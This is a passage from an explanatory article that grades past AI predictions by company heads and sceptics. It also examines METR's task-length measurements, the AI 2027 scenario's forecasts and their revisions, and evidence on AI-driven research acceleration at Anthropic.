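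An effect of 0.2 points would be very hard to detect, since growth normally varies by more than that from year to year. The LEAP experts' median forecast was that white-collar employment in the United States would rise 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend had continued. That would mean noticeably fewer jobs than the trend implied, but the total would still grow.

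## How have the predictions of AI company heads and prominent sceptics fared?

The heads of AI companies and their best-known critics reach far more people than any forecasting panel. They seldom give probabilities, so almost none of them could be given a Brier score, but some have made claims that events could refute. Each of the eight claims below is judged by the speaker's own wording, including hedges such as "may", and a prediction that gives a range of dates has until the last day of that range to come true.

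| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and of an AI company, March 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Too hedged to grade |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | Failed, except perhaps inside AI companies |
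| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, April 2025 | AI will replace most programmers within a year | April 2026 | Failed |
| Schmidt, July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians are "likely" within a year | July 2026 | About on time, judging by results |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist and critic of language models, on the same forecast | It is "pure fantasy" | July 2026 | Failed, judging by results |
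| Marcus, January 2025 | People will hype AI agents all year, but the agents will be unreliable outside narrow uses | End of 2025 | Held |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, January 2022 | A model trained only on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | None | Failed by early 2023 |

### Promises about the next year

Musk's forecast is the clearest miss, and AI Forecast Ledger also counts it as a miss. In 2020 he predicted that AI would become vastly smarter than people in less than five years, which also meant by 2025. Unlike Good, he did not postpone the date as it approached, but both of his predictions were wrong. He was off by at least a year, and the full error won't be known until such a system exists.

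Amodei's claim is harder to settle because he did not say whose code he meant. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, notes that the prediction had not come true by September 2025. Amodei later pointed to the large share of Anthropic's code that its model, Claude, was writing. Most listeners would have taken him to mean code by programmers everywhere, and on that reading he was wrong.

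There is also no agreed way to measure the share of code that AI writes. If a programmer accepts a thousand lines from a model and spends the afternoon rewriting fifty of them, the model wrote 95% of the code, but the programmer may have done most of the work.

AI Forecast Ledger also scores Altman's statement about agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) as a miss. That is harsh, because Altman only said "may", but he doesn't deserve credit for the statement either. Marcus was more accurate about the same year. He points out in *Promises are cheap* that late in 2025, AI could do only 2.5% of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on paid online work. Programming was the main exception.

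Schmidt made his claim about programmers at a conference in Washington, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. By July he was more cautious. He still expected AI to replace junior programmers, but said it needed very senior ones to supervise it.

### Schmidt and Marcus on mathematics

Schmidt made his other forecast on the technology podcast Moonshots (2025), in an episode released on 17 July. He argued that mathematics and programming use much smaller languages than ordinary speech, and that a system can practise both for as long as it has electricity because it needs no outside data. He therefore expected world-class AI mathematicians within a year and world-class AI programmers within one or two. According to Todd, Marcus replied that this was "pure fantasy".

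For ten months Marcus seemed to have the better case. Then in May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, one of the company's public models proved another conjecture, about fifty years old, in an hour on 10 July. Two days after Schmidt's deadline, an Anthropic employee announced that an AI model had resolved a problem open since 1939. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that others had verified the result by the next morning. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement followed in September.

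Whether this makes AI a world-class mathematician depends on what we expect mathematicians to do. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, AI was producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers but was nowhere near as capable as experienced academics. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct but have learned very little from its 166 dense pages. Human researchers had also been closing in on the solution.

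Schmidt never defined "world-class". His forecast was right almost to the week if the term means solving problems that have defeated the best people, but it had not come true by the deadline if the term also covers inventing new theories and choosing which questions matter. Even by that stricter definition, the forecast came too close for "pure fantasy" to be a good description of it. Todd gives Schmidt slightly too much credit by treating this as a prediction that AI would solve a problem like Navier–Stokes, since Schmidt named no particular problem when he made it.

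### Dates for AGI itself

None of the main dates that company heads have given for AGI has passed. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years (Free Press Journal, 2026), so the forecast runs until January 2028. In an essay three months earlier, he had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, which is compatible with any outcome.

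Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has changed his estimate several times.

| When he spoke | Hassabis's estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Five to ten years | About 2031–2036 |
| Spring 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028–late 2029 |

In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) compared Hassabis's January 2026 estimate with the one from spring and sided with the more cautious one. The two ranges meet at 2031, but the middle of his range moved about four years earlier between January and October. Hassabis sets an unusually high standard for AGI. In January he required every human cognitive ability, including the creativity to find a theory like general relativity, as well as physical skill. *Google's AI chief says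 human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but it will let critics in 2030 pick whichever of his forecasts looks worst.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has made far steadier forecasts and states them as probabilities. In 2011 he told Alexander Kruel that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In December 2025 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. By "minimal AGI" he means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also be able to do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years later.

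When 2018 passed without AGI, Legg's 50% should have dropped to 44%, as Marta's would. He kept the same date and probability, so he must have seen enough progress since then to make up the difference. In November 2026 he raised the probability to 65%, Inc. Russia reports, after a run of AI results in mathematics and physics, some of which nobody had independently checked. His Brier score on this question will be 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives by his date and 0.42 if it doesn't. At 50%, it would have been 0.25 either way.

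Other company heads have made AGI easier to reach by choosing a weaker definition. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that AGI had already been achieved. He meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports this alongside a claim by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that AGI would arrive "within the next couple years". Brockman meant a system that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though its abilities would be uneven.

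### What the sceptics got right and wrong

LeCun argued that even a vastly larger language model would never learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, because he thought no text explained anything so obvious. ChatGPT could answer such questions soon after its release, which refutes his example. His broader question, whether a system can understand the physical world from text alone, is a good one, because a model may describe a moving table correctly and still be no use for controlling a robot.

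In 2023 LeCun gave a more general argument. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

With one error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never is. But the formula assumes that the model cannot notice and repair its mistakes. If it repaired 99% of them, the 10,000-token answer would be right about 90% of the time. Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician at Northwestern University, says that within a year AI went from constantly fabricating to producing long arguments that stay on track, according to The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026). LeCun correctly described a weakness of early chatbots, but his argument was a poor guide to how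 long it would last.

In January 2025 he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. This is his most useful prediction for anyone who later assesses his record, and it remains open until January 2030.

Marcus has a mixed record. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling, meaning more data and computing power without new ideas, had failed to produce AGI. This was true, but no other method had produced it either. That August, OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people (Fortune, 2025), which seemed to support him. But investors could infer little from it about the following year, when AI started solving old mathematical problems.

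He and other sceptics were right to doubt that success in mathematics would quickly carry over to other work. Developers had hoped that models trained on problems with checkable answers would also improve at messier tasks, but during 2025 it became apparent that this was happening less than they had hoped, according to 80,000 Hours. Marcus raised the same doubt about OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he wrote that the system could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of proof-checking software "with no generality whatsoever", and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell.

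Marcus also deserves credit for proposing terms on which he could lose. In 2022 he offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and translate mathematical proofs into a form computers can check. Musk did not take the bet. AI systems now write long computer-checked proofs, so AI could meet those terms without being able to cook. Marcus has also bet the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage that AI won't manage eight of ten harder tasks by the end of 2027. That bet is still open, as is his forecast that AGI won't arrive this decade.

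The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Newspapers often list him among the sceptics, but his estimate is around the upper end of the five to ten years that Hassabis gave two months later. Karpathy's date of about 2035 is also much earlier than 2050, the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

The sceptics' predictions have fared best on the economy. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that people who expected AI to improve very fast were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Schmidt's forecast about programmers failed for much the same reason as Hinton's about radiologists. Both men were too quick to assume that employers would dismiss workers whose tasks a machine could do.

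### What do they gain from their forecasts?

A company head who says AGI is near can attract investors and recruits who want to be there when it happens. Marcus argues that executives lose nothing by making such promises, and that Tesla's share price, at nearly 400 times earnings, depends on Musk's talent for making them. In 2026 more than 150 mathematicians and other experts signed a declaration that the industry has "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate its products, according to Futurism's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to "Believe the Hype" About AI*.

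Some motives are political. Hassabis has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. People who want to slow AI down also have a reason to say that time is short. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that their warnings backfired by giving AI companies free publicity and making governments want the technology more.

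Sceptics have interests too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising language models, and LeCun left Meta to found a company developing an alternative to them. Mathematicians who play down AI may be worried about their jobs.

A speaker's motive for making a statement makes it less informative, not false. Suppose a company head would say "AGI is near" with 90% probability if it were near and 80% if it weren't. A listener who thought the chance was 20% should raise it to 22% on hearing the statement. The motive explains why the increase is so small, but it gives no reason to go below 20%. Statements against the speaker's interests are more informative. Hassabis's remark in January 2026 that AI systems were nowhere near AGI is better evidence of what he believed at the time than the same remark from Marcus would be of what Marcus believed.

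### Does "six months" mean six to eighteen?

When a company head says something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to eighteen, or one to three times the stated wait. Schmidt had earlier said on *Moonshots* that the timelines for superintelligence popular in San Francisco were probably too short by a factor of one and a half to two.

The five forecasts from current and former company heads in the table provide little support for Todd's rule. Schmidt's forecast about mathematics fits, with a factor of about one. Under the rule, Amodei had until September 2026, so his forecast fits only if code inside AI companies is enough. Altman's is too hedged to use. Tripling the other two waits gives Schmidt until April 2028 for his forecast about programmers and Musk until the middle of 2029, so neither forecast counts for or against the rule yet.

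The rule fails for Musk's 2019 promise of a million robotaxis in 2020. Tripling that wait gives 2024 at the latest, but Musk had none in service by then. Todd also scored forecasts against only about eighteen months of progress, which was too short to observe a promise being fulfilled two years late. His upper limit of eighteen months on delays may therefore partly reflect the timing of his assessment.

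For distant dates, the correction gives too wide a range to be of much use. Applied to Hassabis's latest estimate, it gives a range of October 2028 to October 2035, which includes Karpathy's date. The correction factor was also estimated from software released within months, and nothing in the record shows that it applies to AGI.

### Which predictions do people remember?

Three of the four misses on AI Forecast Ledger belong to Musk, Amodei and Altman, who are among the most quoted people in the industry. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is more one-sided. Its anonymous keepers sort forecasts into "falsified" and "open", with no category for those that came true, and they include the *Life* quotation that Minsky denied. The archive does not show that Schmidt was nearly right about mathematics. A list of Musk's misses would also omit his remark in January 2026 that mathematics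 would be "extremely trivial for AI", which was vague but directionally correct.

Sceptics' failed predictions are harder to collect, because people who doubt that AI will do something seldom give a date. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many sceptical colleagues said they would worry once AI agents escaped their containment and solved Millennium problems. He complains that some people now claim nobody ever doubted such things and name a new feat that would impress them. They can then drop the old test without counting it as a failed prediction. Company heads also change the test when they announce AGI under a weaker definition.

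The eight statements in the table are also famous, so their success rate would be weak evidence of how often either side is right. They are more useful for comparing kinds of claim. Schmidt did well at predicting what AI could solve but badly at predicting whom it would replace, although he made both forecasts within four months of each other.

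## What do the task-length trend and the AI 2027 scenario predict, and have they held?

Company heads rarely explain how they arrive at their AGI dates, but METR and the AI Futures Project publish their methods, so outsiders can check the arithmetic without waiting for AGI. METR measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete and how fast that length grows. The AI Futures Project used METR's trend in the model behind AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two and a half years.

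### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. A test easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, can't distinguish between the models of 2025, because they would all get nearly everything right. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem by combining tasks of very different difficulty and placing them on a common scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete each one.

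METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on three sets of tasks. The shortest tasks are 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The longer ones include AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Such a curve has the form

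*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. These two points imply that β is about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would complete 98% of one-minute tasks but only 17% of tasks that take a person a month, and it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 20 seconds. A 12-hour horizon means that the model would fail about half of the tasks at that length, so an employer couldn't necessarily leave it to do a 12-hour job safely. The 12 hours are the time a person would need, and the model may finish much faster.

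### How fast horizons have grown

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. It left out 19 other models, partly because some were no longer available and others were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The new estimates showed a clear acceleration.

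| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | About 7 months |
| Since 2019, larger task set | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| Since 2023, larger task set | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| Since 2024, larger task set | 89 days (2.9 months) |

In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to 12. Corrections of this size matter little for long-range forecasts. If horizons double every four months, starting from 12 hours instead of 14.5 delays the date of reaching any longer horizon by about a month.

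METR's lack of long tasks is a bigger problem. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains that the tasks in the original set took people at most 16 hours. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate, and that the estimates for the best models are especially noisy. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

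### When would an AI system complete a month-long task?

Megan Kinniment of METR counts a month as 167 working hours, according to 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, a Taiwanese news report. Starting from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, the horizon must double

log₂(167 ÷ 12) ≈ 3.8 times.

That takes 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 27 months if it doubles every seven. The 80% horizon starts much lower, at 1 hour 10 minutes, and needs 7.2 doublings.

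| Success rate on a month-long task | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 80% | June 2028 | April 2030 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by more than a year on the faster trend and by two years on the slower one. A date quoted from this trend is therefore incomplete without both the success rate and the doubling time.

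The length of tasks that AI can complete half the time has grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend. In 2025 METR's researchers used that trend to predict that AI would reach month-long tasks by about early 2030. But the length rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling every 3.3 months on average. On the seven-month trend, it would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027.

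Even a correct extrapolation would not give a date for AGI, because all the tasks involve software or research, and METR acknowledges that AI's abilities vary greatly between kinds of work. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that many people had misread the study as confirming that AGI would arrive within five years.

### The AI 2027 scenario and its feedback loop

*AI 2027* describes a fictional American company whose AI systems do more and more of its research. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record. In the story, the company has a superhuman programmer by March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher that summer and a system far beyond human intelligence around the end of the year. The scenario was one detailed possibility rather than the authors' median forecast. When it appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028,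 and Lifland's was later.

The authors have since renamed some of the milestones and defined them by what a company would choose to do:

- An automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
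- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the authors' definition of AGI.

AI advances quickly in the AI 2027 scenario because better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. The same feedback led Cotra to shorten her forecast in 2022.

Faster programming alone has a limited effect. Suppose programming takes half of a researcher's time and waiting for experiments takes the rest. If AI makes programming 20 times faster, research goes only 1.9 times faster, because the experiments take as long as before. The feedback therefore depends on whether AI can also choose better experiments, a skill AI 2027 calls "research taste", and on how much computing power the company has.

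### The dispute over the curve

The original model extrapolated METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman programmer. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, a physicist and blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of this curve. He objected that it reaches an infinite horizon within a few years regardless of the data, that there was little evidence for it, and that the measured horizon hardly affected the result.

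His point about the measured horizon is easy to check. Suppose an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from the 1 hour 10 minutes of Opus 4.6, the horizon must double 10.7 times. If each doubling takes four months, that is 43 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, *n* doublings take

4 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months,

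which gives 27 months for 10.7 doublings and never exceeds 40 however many are needed.

| 80% horizon in February 2026 | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 10 minutes | September 2029 | May 2028 |
| 1 minute | October 2031 | November 2028 |

Under the faster curve, a model limited to one-minute tasks would be only six months behind Opus 4.6, so the forecast comes mostly from the assumed curve.

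Lifland corrected errors in the model but defended the expectation that doublings would get faster. A good argument for this is that an AI system as capable as skilled people in every respect could complete a task of any length that they can, so at some point its horizon would have to grow faster than any steady doubling allows. Todd similarly argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a system that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. These are reasons to expect faster doublings eventually, but they don't establish when the acceleration would begin or how sharp it would be.

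The AI Futures Project replaced the model around the end of 2025. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that the time-horizon method still had "huge weaknesses". People disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve, and it was unclear what horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

They therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

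The present uplift is hard to establish. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an average of 4 in a survey. Using 1.04 in the same calculation moves the date to 2030, and using 4 moves it to September 2027.

The AI Futures Project's third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the main assumptions for each method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

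### Has reality kept up with the scenario?

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. In August 2026, they and Halstead put the figure at 70% to 90%. Counting from April 2025, the scenario's superhuman programmer was due after 23 months, in March 2027. It would arrive in March 2028 at 65% of the scenario's pace, in January 2028 at 70%, and in May 2027 at 90%.

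This is a good record for such a detailed and extreme-sounding scenario, though the authors graded their own work. The record mostly covers the period when AI still contributed little to research in the scenario. The scenario could therefore describe 2025 and 2026 well and still be wrong about the later feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research.

The AI 2027 authors first moved their forecasts later, then earlier. By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for AGI from 2028 to about 2030. The table shows the authors' median dates for an automated coder, which should arrive before AGI.

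| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | — |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | — |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the shift in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR's new data showed faster growth, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, perhaps a third of his total revision.

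The August medians don't show how much the forecasters differed in confidence. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version of the AI Futures Project's model, with eight adjustable numbers, which predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

### What METR found at Anthropic

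In November 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its forecast again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining the benchmark scores of unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and records of how employees used AI. They also held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

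METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. That index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

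The confidence interval doesn't include every source of uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The choice of index may also matter. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end.

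According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which could also make Anthropic look faster now. METR also acknowledged that the index could exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgement very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Employees told METR that AI contributed more by helping human researchers than by working fully autonomously. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

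Other causes were important in late 2025, and progress can accelerate without any feedback from AI to research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to the reasoning models that companies began to sell in 2024. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the recent acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff and experiments without changing how fast its training runs grow.

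Outsiders can't check most of METR's case because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing exactly what drives the research speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI had accelerated research.

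METR had not started out expecting this result, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That makes wishful interpretation less likely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

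### The forecast of 10 November

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. One way to get this figure is to use the 80% as an exponent, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The result is sensitive to METR's uncertainty. The same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.3 if progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, and 2.4 if it is three times as fast.

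In the original scenario, AI would not provide a 1.7-fold speed-up until about five months later. The AI Futures Project's August model also made a speed-up of that size by November very unlikely, with a probability below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three. If METR is right, the model failed an important test within three months because it underestimated how soon the speed-up would come.

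All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given that a 50% chance by the end of 2028. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

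| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Use the August model, but keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

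Most of these methods depend on figures from Anthropic or its employees, so an error in those figures could affect several rows. The earliest date is also the least convincing. To get it, the authors took thousands of simulated futures and discarded the great majority, in which AI's speed-up was still below 1.7. That would be appropriate if the 1.7 were certain. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implied slower growth in AI's contribution than most of the remaining simulations had shown.

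A surprising measurement should change a forecast, but an uncertain one should not replace it. Suppose someone gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7. Suppose also that METR would publish a report like this 60% of the time if the speed-up were that large and 10% of the time if it were smaller. After reading the report, they should raise their probability to

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%.

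The real authors had other evidence and may reasonably have decided that the 4% was too low to begin with. But a reader who trusted the August model should not assume that the 1.7 is correct.

### Naam's evidence from real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's benchmark and the AI 2027 scenario both greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have published their models' success rates on internal tasks of different lengths. From these rates, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools.

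He compares these figures with METR horizons estimated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a gain of about five points has corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario's figure is too high by a factor of more than 100.

A large gap need not mean a long delay, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at the benchmark's four-month pace. Naam's finding about growth is stronger evidence against short timelines. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied. If that continues, the gap will keep growing and the benchmark will become a worse guide to real work.

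METR had already acknowledged that its task lengths are times for a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as two hours might therefore take a company's own expert 12 minutes. Naam accepts this, but even after allowing for a factor of ten, a threefold gap remains at OpenAI and a fourfold one at Google. AI agents also often repair software well enough to pass the SWE-bench Verified tests, but according to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain the software would reject about half of those repairs, which supports Naam's case.

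The companies' figures have weaknesses too. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of requests are impossible for any system because the instructions are wrong, a model must complete 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. On the curve for Opus 4.6, this reduces the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 7, though the model is as capable as before. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but nobody knows precisely how many requests were faulty. Employees may also give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the improvement.

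| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Success on well-specified software and research tasks | Few tasks long enough for the best models |
| Anthropic's capabilities index | Combined scores on many benchmarks | Covers tasks that are easy to check |
| Employees' estimates of uplift | How much faster people think AI makes them | People may exaggerate, and a company doesn't speed up as much as its staff |
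| OpenAI's and Google's success rates | Success on tasks that employees actually give to AI | The mix of tasks may change from month to month |

METR and Naam could both be right about the present. Suppose a job takes a researcher an hour, an AI system completes it 60% of the time, and writing the request and checking the result takes ten minutes. On average the researcher needs 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34 minutes, so the work goes about 1.8 times as fast, even though the system is far below 80% reliability on hour-long jobs. Short horizons on real work therefore don't refute METR's estimate, because most of the acceleration METR found came from AI helping people.

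They are a bigger problem for the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Such a system would have to notice its own failures and handle vague instructions for weeks, with no employee to take over when it went wrong. OpenAI's figures from June to October show only slow progress towards that. Anthropic's unreleased models may be further ahead, but the company has not published comparable figures for them.

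## When do forecasters now expect AGI, and why do they disagree?

The AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, one of the earliest dates backed by published calculations. Other forecasters expect AGI in the 2030s, the 2040s or later, but they rarely mean the same thing by "AGI".

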